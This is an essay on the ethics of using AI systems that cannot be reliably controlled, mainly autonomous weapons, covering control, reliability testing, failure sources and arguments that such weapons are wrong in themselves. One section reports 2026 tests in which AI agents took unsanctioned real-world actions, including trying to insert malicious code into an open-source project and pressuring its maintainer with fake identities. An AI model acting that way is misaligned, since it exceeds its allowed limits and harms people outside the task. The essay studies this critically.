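# Whether it is morally permissible to use AI systems that cannot be reliably controlled

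## What reliable control means and when a use is permissible

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive cars, read medical scans and help armed forces find targets, but nobody can guarantee that they will always do what their users intend. Whether people may use them anyway is a question of applied ethics. Much of the philosophical writing on it concerns weapons, where the question is hardest because an error can kill someone who has no part in the fighting. People disagree partly about facts, such as how often a system fails, and partly about what control is and what sort of wrong, if any, a person commits by using something she does not fully control.

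### The parts of control

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles an area until its sensors find a target. Its task is to destroy armoured vehicles on a road behind enemy lines, and no person approves the individual strike. Its software compares the camera picture with a stored description of an armoured vehicle. A lorry carrying steel pipes under a tarpaulin matches closely enough that the munition dives and kills the driver, a civilian. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems, calls this an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that the commanders did not mean to target.

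The commander could have prevented this death in any of three ways. She could have foreseen it, if she had learned from trials that the software misidentifies loaded lorries as troop carriers. She could have set tighter limits, such as confining the weapon to a stretch of road that only military traffic uses. Or one of her crew could have watched the camera picture and called off the dive. Control consists of the abilities to foresee, to limit, and to stop or correct what a system does, and users can have one of these without the others.

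A munition with no radio link may still be predictable. If trials show that at dusk it dives at any long vehicle with a high load, the commander knows what to expect, though she cannot intervene after launch. Gunners likewise cannot recall an artillery shell, but they have a good idea of where it will land. A munition can also be confined without being predictable. If it carries fuel for twenty minutes and cannot leave an area five kilometres by five, it endangers no one outside that area, but the commander may have no idea which vehicles within the area it will strike.

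An abort button helps only if the operator notices the mistake in time. If the screen labels the lorry an armoured vehicle and the dive takes four seconds, she will probably not stop the attack. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, discusses a similar civilian case. In 2018 an experimental self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian, and the safety driver on board seems not to have had enough control over the car to prevent it.

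Control therefore comes in degrees, and it has several dimensions. Nyholm lists them: whether a system follows one's wishes or instructions, how well one understands it, whether one can monitor it, how precisely and how often one can intervene, and whether one can change it or switch it off. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver can control a car in rain or when tired, conditions in which a poor driver would lose control. Different people may also hold different parts of it. In the lorry case, the engineers understand the image software, the commander drew the box on the map, and an operator has the button. Together they have a good deal of control, yet perhaps none of them could have saved the lorry driver.

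Official requirements are similar. The Department of Defense wants testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else break off or request the operator's input. Trained operators must have a clear procedure for deactivating it. After a meeting of experts in 2017, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, called for predictability and reliability, human supervision with the ability to intervene, and limits on the task, targets, surroundings, duration and range of movement. The ICRC argues that there must be a close connection between what the person activating the weapon intended and what the specific attack does, and that it is not enough for humans to have built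 and activated the weapon.

Both bodies attach these requirements to a vaguer standard. The US phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while many others use "meaningful human control". Neither phrase has an agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats said at the United Nations in 2016 that the US phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026.

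Reliable control here requires all three abilities and a known, low failure rate.

### Known rates, unknown rates and misuse

Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do, for a stated task, setting and user. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* gives the example of a rifle that works well in a temperate forest, jams more often in a swamp and jams more often still in a sandy desert. A soldier in any of those places would have little use for a single reliability figure. Predictability is how well a given person can foresee what the system will do. A munition that wrongly dives at every lorry carrying pipes is unreliable on a road those lorries use, but perfectly predictable to anyone who has read about this behaviour in a trial report.

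We can learn little about a system's failure rate from a single accident. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, illustrate this with the malaria drug mefloquine. Suppose that no more than one patient in a thousand ought to hallucinate after taking it. If one patient hallucinates, we can't tell from that case alone whether the drug meets the standard. Someone has to count the side effects across everyone who took it and weigh them against the protection it gives. Similarly, the lorry driver's death is compatible with a weapon that hits a lorry once in ten attacks or once in ten thousand.

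If someone has measured how often a weapon makes mistakes, a commander can compare that rate with the danger from other ways of doing the job. Often nobody has measured it, or the tests didn't match the conditions in which the weapon will be used. A weapon that mistakenly hits a lorry in one attack out of twenty still has nearly a 5 per cent chance of getting through sixty independent trial attacks without such a mistake. Those trials may also have used one country's lorries in clear weather, against an enemy who was not trying to fool the sensors. The Department of Defense lists decoys, jamming, software errors and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, and test results may not hold when any of these occurs. A weapon with an unknown error rate may be excellent, but the commander has no good grounds for thinking so.

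Misuse is different from either. Simpson and Müller describe a driver who takes a 7-ton truck across a bridge with a posted limit of 5 tons. The bridge collapses, and the driver is responsible, because the engineers built it to carry the posted limit. Likewise, suppose that the munition's manual restricts it to open desert, with a warning about lorries, and a commander sends it over a market road. The weapon has not malfunctioned, and the result was predictable from the manual. The commander would be to blame for choosing to use it there, whatever one thinks about unreliable machines in general.

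US policy accepts that some failures will happen. The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and it rules out doing this by never firing. The definition leaves open the moral question of what makes a level acceptable.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US directive and the ICRC (2026) use nearly the same words to define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. The ICRC adds that the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description of a target. Because of this design, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where, even if it works perfectly.

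The definition concerns what the weapon does, not its looks or the sophistication of its software. As A News points out, some autonomous weapons use no AI at all. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous in the Pentagon's sense. An anti-vehicle mine nearly fits the wording too, though the directive excludes mines by name. A weapon with an abort button still counts as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without waiting for anyone to press a button. People may therefore have a fair amount of control over an autonomous weapon and too little over one that isn't autonomous.

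A remotely piloted drone, such as the American Predator or Reaper, falls outside the definition when a person picks the target and fires. So does software that only recommends targets, since a person still has to choose among them and order the attack. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in 2026 that the department's AI does not itself select or strike targets. Bloomberg's report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, also describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 that anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. What the directive calls a semi-autonomous weapon falls between these cases and an autonomous weapon. It engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. One example is a missile that homes in by itself on a tank chosen by its operator.

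The boundaries are not sharp, and the Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for the US Congress, notes that states have not agreed on an international definition. One difficulty is that a group of targets can split up. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what a human selected.

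The same machine can also operate in more than one way, so an outsider who knows only what the hardware can do cannot tell whether it is acting autonomously. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. According to a United Nations panel report quoted in Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones and similar munitions hunted down convoys and retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and their programming needed no data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes that the Kargu-2 was acting autonomously.

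### The moral terms

An act is morally permissible if it is not wrong, even if it is not admirable or the best thing the person could have done. It can be morally permissible but illegal, or the reverse. Permissibility applies to particular uses of a machine rather than to the machine itself, so sending a munition over an empty desert has to be judged separately from sending it over a market road.

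Some acts are wrong because of their likely results. Driving at 150 kilometres an hour is wrong on a street where children play, but may be fine on a closed racetrack. Other acts seem wrong because of the kind of act they are. Many people would say that a sheriff who frames an innocent man to calm a riot does wrong even if this ends the riot and saves lives. Such an act is traditionally called *malum in se*, Latin for "wrong in itself". The distinction affects what could justify using an unreliable AI weapon. If the objection is about results, a lower failure rate or using the weapon where fewer people are at risk could answer it. But if using something one cannot control is wrong in itself, only more control would answer the objection.

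The philosopher Judith Thomson distinguished infringing a right, which is acting against it, from violating a right, which is infringing it without justification. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. If she is permitted to turn it, doing so infringes the one worker's right not to be killed but does not violate it. Simpson and Müller apply this distinction to war. On their account, a killing in war is unjust only if it violates the victim's right not to be attacked.

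Some people in war have lost that right, at least for the time being. On the conventional view, they are the combatants on every side. A non-combatant is someone in a war zone whom nobody may attack, either a civilian like the lorry driver or a soldier who has surrendered. Some philosophers instead draw the line by how far a person contributes to an unjust threat, so that soldiers with a just cause are not legitimate targets either. Simpson and Müller take no side, and their argument can be restated for either view.

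Under the principle of distinction, people may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Attacks that follow this rule can still kill civilians, so the law imposes separate duties, including to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions. The lorry case is hard to judge under the rule because the commander directed her attack at armoured vehicles, but the munition struck the lorry instead. Whether she complied with the principle or carried out an indiscriminate attack, which the law also forbids, depends on what she could foresee and limit when she launched the weapon.

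### The two positions

Some writers hold that using a system that cannot be reliably controlled, especially as a weapon, is wrong in itself. On this view, a person who releases deadly force that she cannot foresee, confine or call back is not properly aiming it at anyone, and if only enemy soldiers die, she has been lucky. Alex Leveringhaus surveys three better-known arguments against autonomous weapons: that no one can be held responsible for some of the harms they cause, that death by machine is incompatible with human dignity, and that they replace human agency with artificial agency. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow examines the claim that such weapons are "evil in themselves" because their use fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. He finds the basis for this claim weaker than some critics have maintained, but still strong enough to demand a prohibition. None of these arguments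 depends on machines killing more civilians than soldiers do.

The opposing group holds that some failures are tolerable, since people already live with bridges, drugs and soldiers that sometimes fail. The roboticist Ronald Arkin requires only that an autonomous weapon behave better than the average human soldier. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* defends this standard by pointing to how often human combatants commit war crimes. Simpson and Müller reach a similar conclusion without adding up lives. They argue that the level of reliability morality requires, which they call the tolerance level, need not be perfection. They say the weapon must expose non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. If a weapon met both conditions and people used it within its set limits, the lorry driver's death could infringe his right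 without violating it, and nobody would be to blame.

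## How unreliable AI behaviour arises and how it is measured

Anyone who argues that an AI system fails rarely enough to use needs to know how often it fails. Engineers can work this out for a bridge largely from its design, but it is harder for AI because nobody writes down most of what the software does. To build the munition's image software, engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures. They then train a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers match the labels. Afterwards they know how well the network does on the pictures they have, but they usually don't know which features of the pictures it relies on or how it will handle a kind of picture they never collected.

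### Where failures come from

AI systems can become unreliable when they are used in settings unlike their training data. John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks to find pneumonia in X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new ones from the original hospitals. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another, so a network could get many answers right by recognising the hospital instead of the disease, a shortcut that is useless elsewhere. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies on autonomous weapons, use the term "brittleness" for a similar weakness, in which AI systems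 struggle with tasks only slightly different from those they were built for. For example, a munition trained on summer pictures of armoured vehicles may do badly when the vehicles have snow on them.

A system can also learn a different goal from the one its designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program by trial and error to reach a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. It had learned to go right, and no score from the training levels could have revealed this, because going right always led to the coin in those levels. In a weapon this may be worse than brittleness, because a drone that skilfully pursues the wrong target will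 use its bomb, while one that recognises nothing may return without using it.

Opacity makes both problems hard to spot. Engineers can print out every number in a network and still be unable to explain why it labelled a lorry a tank. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* that assault dogs and human soldiers are opaque too, yet both can be highly reliable. He is right that opacity doesn't make a system unreliable, but engineers who cannot reason from the design can judge its reliability only by its track record. Armies have a much longer track record with dogs and soldiers than with any particular neural network.

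Some systems keep learning while they are in use. In 2016 OxPol, the University of Oxford's politics blog, described a 2002 experiment at a science centre in Yorkshire in which learning robots hunted one another. Someone left one of them, a two-foot robot called Gaak, alone for fifteen minutes. It followed a barrier until it found a gap, crossed the car park and reached the M1 motorway, where a driver nearly hit it. The incident doesn't show that learning caused the escape, because a robot with a fixed program for following walls might have got out the same way. The article's more serious point is that nobody can adequately test a weapon that keeps changing, because it will have changed again by the time it is used in battle.

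Opponents can cause failures on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre (2023) describes a trial in which engineers from DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent six days training a system to detect approaching people by having marines walk around in front of it. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. An enemy might also make a harmless object look like a target, or feed a weapon false sensor data, which according to OxPol could let the enemy take control of the weapon.

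Finally, systems that work properly alone can behave badly together. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that a textbook about flies was on sale at Amazon for more than $23 million. Two sellers had left the pricing to software, and neither program had malfunctioned. One set its price at 0.9983 times the competitor's and the other at 1.270589 times, so each round of adjustments raised both prices by about 27 per cent. Cools and Maathuis list such interactions between the subsystems of a single weapon as one reason nobody can fully assure its reliability in military operations.

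### The claim that nobody can control advanced AI

Better data and longer testing would reduce some of these failures, but the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people cannot fully control advanced AI even in principle. He deliberately considers the hardest case, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) that keeps improving itself. He also requires safety to be certain, because he thinks partial safety is worth nothing when human extinction is possible.

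His main argument starts with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that she probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes her to the gym without waiting for an order, because a workout would be good for her. As the car moves away from literal obedience, it can better protect her from her own bad orders, but she has less control over it.

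Yampolskiy then argues that none of the four kinds of control gives people both safety and control. His objection to explicit control is a paradox in which someone orders the AI to disobey. If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. Under delegated control, the AI decides. Even if it aimed at what people would want if they were wiser, it would be serving those imagined people instead of actual ones. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, so he thinks they trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

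Yampolskiy also draws on results from other fields, including a theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby according to which the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), which he wrote with the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt, argues more simply that to control a superintelligence, people would have to explain and predict its choices and verify those explanations and predictions. But anyone who could predict exactly how it would pursue its goals would have to be as intelligent as it is.

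The paradox proves very little. No soldier can obey the order "Disobey!" either, and nobody concludes that armies cannot control their soldiers. The car's designers could have it ignore self-contradictory orders, and the passenger would lose nothing she cares about. The premise about prediction is more serious, but people can often predict what someone will be unable to do without predicting each move. A prison guard may not know what a clever prisoner is planning but still know that he won't get through the wall. Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence would find a way past any barrier, and that nobody could unplug a system with copies in many data centres. These forecasts may be true, but he hasn't proved them.

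Several of the researchers Yampolskiy quotes think control may be possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been very pessimistic about humanity's chances, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every possible design of mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. Paul Christiano thinks that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that nobody can solve it. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter note that designers choose the system's goals, and that greater intelligence is no threat in a system that only tries to help. Yampolskiy objects that none of them has proved that control is possible. He is right, but the lack of such a proof does not show that control is impossible.

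His choice of the worst case also limits what his argument shows about other systems. He notes that a method for controlling a self-improving superintelligence would presumably work on simpler machines, but people might control a loitering munition well even if they could never control a superintelligence. He grants that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and that people could have very beneficial AI with only slight risk if they gave up some capability. Reliable control in the ordinary sense requires a known, low failure rate, not certainty, so his argument matters most for systems where even one failure would be unacceptable.

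### How many trials it takes

For everything else, someone has to find out the rate. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its munition wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 100 of the civilian lorries it meets. In each trial a remotely driven lorry passes under the munition, which either dives at it or doesn't. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants enough trials that a weapon with an error rate of *p* or worse would get through all of them at most 5 per cent of the time:

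(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 in 100, a tester needs 299 independent trials without a mistake. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956. The number of trials for a rate *p* is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up. When *p* is small, this is roughly 3/*p*, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

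The 95 per cent means that a weapon with an error rate at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95 per cent of the time. It is often misread as the chance that the weapon is good. A good weapon can also fail: if its true error rate is 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the limit, it will still make at least one mistake in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. If it makes exactly one mistake, the manufacturer needs about 470 trials in all to support the same claim.

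Very rare failures take an enormous amount of testing to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much driverless cars would need. Traffic accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure no more people than human drivers do. Companies can therefore measure common failures long before they can measure the worst ones.

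Engineers had run into this problem decades earlier with conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With ten thousand copies they would wait 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate. Fixing faults along the way doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which programmers removed bugs one by one, to extrapolate how many bugs the programmers would have to remove from each program to reach that reliability. One program would need 23 bugs removed, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

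Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, so the ones that remain are rare, and removing each of them helps less. In one military command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after the fortieth failure and 1,054 after the hundred-and-thirtieth. This less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much running time. In other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

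There are exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, sixteen days of testing could be enough to meet even their extreme standard. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, argues that testers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The munition is poorly suited to such testing because its camera delivers many pictures a second and enemies try to fool it. But not every weapon needs a failure rate of one in a billion, and 299 or even 30,000 trials may be affordable, especially if a good simulator can replace some of the flights.

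### When the figures no longer apply

The formula works only if the trials are independent, the error rate stays the same, and the test situations are a fair sample of the real ones. Suppose the munition never attacks a lorry by day but attacks one in ten at dusk. It could pass 299 daytime trials, or 299,000, and still have a 10 per cent error rate at dusk. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that no method existed for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The X-ray study suggests that this is still a problem with machine learning.

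A software update produces a new program, which the earlier trials did not test. Most of the models that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed assume that repairs work, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much damage that fault could do. The worry is greater with a neural network, because retraining it to leave lorries alone can change how it responds to buses. Unless the engineers can show that a change leaves the rest of the behaviour intact, they have to start the trials again from zero. A manufacturer who updates the software every week and needs 30,000 trials per version may never finish testing. A system that keeps learning while in use can change between one trial and the next.

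An enemy can also make a measured error rate misleading, because the rate is an average over the situations a weapon is likely to meet, and an intelligent opponent chooses the situations. If the munition misreads one vehicle marking in 10,000, an enemy who captures a working copy can search for that marking and paint it on all his vehicles. The weapon will then fail nearly every time, though its software hasn't changed. More random trials wouldn't have helped much. The testers would have needed people who tried as hard as the enemy to break the weapon, and even then they would have learned only how well it withstood the attacks those people thought of.

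Errors may also come in clusters. A thousand drones with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas human gunners make different mistakes at different times. Two weapons with the same average error rate can therefore carry different risks. One might mistakenly kill a lorry driver every few months, while the other kills none for years and then kills a whole convoy of drivers in one afternoon.

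### Reliability for a task, a place and a user

Wood draws a more optimistic lesson from the importance of conditions. He argues that because reliability always depends on the task, the setting and the user, it cannot support a blanket verdict on a weapon, but it can guide people in using the weapon well. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, took a similar view of software in general. It wrote that no system "can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions", so a useful claim of dependability has to state explicitly what it covers.

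Wood's example of a rifle that often jams in a sandy desert shows why reliability depends partly on the user. A trained marine who clears sand from the breach and keeps it out of the sensitive parts may achieve his aim more reliably in the desert than a random civilian would with the same rifle in a laboratory. Similarly, an autonomous weapon's reliability depends on the people who maintain it, arm it, fix its software and respond to enemy jamming, so laboratory tests of the machine alone would miss much of this.

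Wood's other example is the anti-radiation missile, which destroys radar stations and jammers. It generally locks on to the strongest radio source in its search area and flies into it, and it usually can't tell a military source from a civilian one. If a commander fires it into an area with both, it may hit a civilian transmitter. Wood doesn't count this as unreliability, because the missile did what anyone who knew its rules would have expected. He blames the commander for negligently using it in the wrong place. He thinks the right setting can also make up for a lack of supervision. He would arguably allow a fully autonomous system to clear an enemy trench with no human watching, if the trench is purely military and the system can only operate there for a short time.

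These examples count against blanket claims that all autonomous weapons are too unreliable, but they are easier than many real cases. The missile's rule fits in a sentence, so a commander can tell in advance where it will misbehave. If a neural network mistakes loaded lorries for troop carriers, nobody can state the rule behind its errors until someone notices the pattern. Wood says that a weapon must be predictable to count as reliable, yet he also accepts opaque systems as reliable. These views are consistent if predictability means knowing the weapon's error rate rather than what it will do in each case, but the commander must then rely on trials again to estimate that rate.

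If reliability depends on task, setting and user, as Wood holds, then testing may also need many more trials, because evidence for one combination may not carry over to another. Three tasks, four settings and two kinds of crew make twenty-four combinations. At 299 trials without a failure for each, supporting a claimed failure rate below 1 in 100 would take 7,176 trials. Engineers could reduce this number if they knew which differences matter, but for opaque software they often don't. Wood notes that a sandstorm can make a reliable system unreliable within the hour, so the commander also needs a way to notice when conditions fall outside the range tested. He doesn't settle how reliable a system must be, which depends on the tolerance level.

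### What AI agents did in 2026

Some of the newest evidence comes from AI agents, which are language models (neural networks that produce text) with tools that let them run programs or use websites and work through long tasks without a person approving each step. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and used invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. He refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

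Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent). These percentages are less reliable than they look, even for this exercise, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, so the result resembles a single episode involving several agents more than ten separate failures.

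The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full capability. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, the prompt wrongly suggested that the task could not be solved within its limits. AISI thinks this contributed to the misbehaviour, because nearly impossible tasks seem to make models more likely to break rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. None of the agents tried to break out of the isolated test system.

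In October AISI and Anthropic published further experiments. The journalist Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, again with the usual safeguards off. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. AISI edited the summary from which the model resumed work to state clearly that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not reduce the rate of attack. The model often agreed that the attack was harmful and then carried it out, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. So asking an opaque system for its reasons may reveal little about what it will do next.

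Kumari mentions incidents similar to the one in AISI's exercise, involving Meta's model Muse Spark and OpenAI-linked evaluations on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. She says they exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. Such incidents are therefore evidence about how well people contain the agents they test, as well as about the agents.

The behaviour does not seem unique to Mythos 5 either, although in Anthropic's replays that model was much more prone to it than the other three. Kumari reports that AISI noted other models also carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects in simulated tests.

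None of AISI's or Anthropic's figures measures how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, rightly warns against reading AISI's numbers as a failure rate for commercial products. Customers don't normally get the models with the filters off, and most don't ask for help with hacking. The 83 per cent figure is even further from a rate for ordinary use, because the researchers measured it from a moment they already knew could lead to an attack. If only one job in 100,000 reached such a moment, an 83 per cent chance of attack would mean fewer than one attack in 100,000 jobs.

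Agents could also behave worse in real use than in tests in some respects. Real users give agents longer jobs with less supervision, and criminals try to manipulate them. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed the exercise was fictional, so they might behave better or worse when nothing looks like a test. Even if only one job in 100,000 failed, a company that runs ten million jobs a day would have a hundred failures a day.

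The tests show that such behaviour is possible without an instruction or an outside attacker, and that one agent can use what another has left behind. Even if all 122 of AISI's runs had gone well, and the runs had been independent, AISI could have ruled out only failure rates above about 2.4 per cent in that exercise. Finding the rate in ordinary use requires recording what happens there. On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as, roughly, a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight without anyone having directed it. Eurasia Review recommends that organisations also report near misses in a common format. Those reports would still not yield a failure rate unless companies also disclosed how many jobs their agents had finished without an incident or near miss.

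## The argument that using uncontrollable technology is wrong in itself

Better testing and reporting would tell people more about how often AI systems fail. Some critics think that no failure rate could settle whether to use them as weapons. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the user of a weapon cannot control its effects, she cannot aim it at a legitimate target.
2. It is wrong to use force that one cannot aim at a legitimate target, whatever the results.
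3. Therefore, it is wrong to use a weapon whose effects one cannot control, whatever the results.

If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But to apply the argument to the loitering munition, a critic must also show that the commander cannot control the munition's effects, in the same sense of "cannot control" as in the first premise.

Imagining a perfectly reliable weapon, which attacks only the enemy soldiers and equipment its user wants to attack, helps show how much an argument of this kind depends on control. If the argument still counts against this weapon, its real objection is to something other than unreliability. The argument about aiming does not count against the weapon, because its user can aim it.

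### Weapons that are evil in themselves

The second premise comes from the just war tradition, which concerns when and how people may fight. Many of its writers say that armies must never use means that are *mala in se*. In *Explaining the Principle of Mala in Se*, Dige (2012) traces the phrase to criminal law, which separated acts wrong by nature from acts wrong only because a law forbids them. He quotes the philosopher Brian Orend's list of such means from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* (2005). The list includes mass rape, genocide, poison, disguising soldiers as Red Cross staff, forcing prisoners to fight their own side, and "using weapons whose effects cannot be controlled, like biological agents".

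Biological agents are the standard example of uncontrollable technology because an attacker can't control how far they spread after choosing where to release them. If a general sprays smallpox over an enemy barracks, the soldiers will infect their nurses and families, then people in neutral countries, and perhaps the general's own troops.

Only this last item on Orend's list has much to do with control. A campaign of mass rape would be no better if an army planned and supervised every detail. So uncontrollable weapons need their own explanation. Dige considers whether the whole category can be reduced to two other rules of war, which forbid attacking the wrong people and doing disproportionate harm. He thinks these rules leave something out, because some means make individuals suffer in ways that nobody should have to endure, however guilty they are. But this doesn't explain what is wrong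 with losing control, since a soldier killed by a stray munition need not suffer more than one killed by a well-aimed shell. The best explanation for including uncontrollable weapons on the list is that they reach people whom nobody may attack.

### Wallach's case against autonomous weapons

In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2017), the ethicist Wendell Wallach extends the category of *mala in se* (things wrong in themselves) to autonomous weapons, which he also argues are unpredictable. He had long supported a ban, and he testified at a United Nations meeting on the subject in Geneva in April 2016.

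Wallach says that nothing short of a law of physics is perfectly predictable, so weapons can only be more or less predictable. Complex systems that adapt to their surroundings will sometimes surprise their users. He cites Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which are bound to happen occasionally in very complicated systems even if nobody does anything wrong. People and machines can also confuse each other. In December 1999, the operators of a Global Hawk, an uncrewed American aircraft, misunderstood what it was doing after a successful landing. It veered off the runway and its nose collapsed in the desert, causing $5.3 million in damage. Wallach doubts that more autonomy would prevent such accidents, because people find it harder to anticipate what a more intelligent machine will do.

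He concludes that even a low-risk autonomous weapon will occasionally kill non-combatants or start or escalate a conflict. He measures risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, so a larger warhead means greater risk. A nuclear missile might go wrong no more often than a machine gun, but it could destroy a city. He therefore wants states to prohibit autonomous systems that can launch nuclear weapons, and he calls it foolhardy to deploy any system that can alter its own programming. He expects military planners to accept the risks of less powerful weapons. Because his argument depends on likely results, it is very strong against autonomous nuclear weapons but has little force against a weapon with a small warhead and a low failure rate.

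Wallach hardly mentions unpredictability when he argues that machines that select targets and start lethal attacks are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. His reasons are that they lack discrimination, empathy and the ability to weigh civilian deaths against military gains, and that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. A perfectly reliable weapon would still have no empathy and still not be answerable for anyone's death, so those two objections would apply to it as much as to a munition that hits lorries. If the *mala in se* argument succeeds, it shows that the weapons are wrong in themselves, but it barely depends on whether they can be controlled. Wallach's other argument does depend on control, but doesn't show that the weapons are wrong in themselves.

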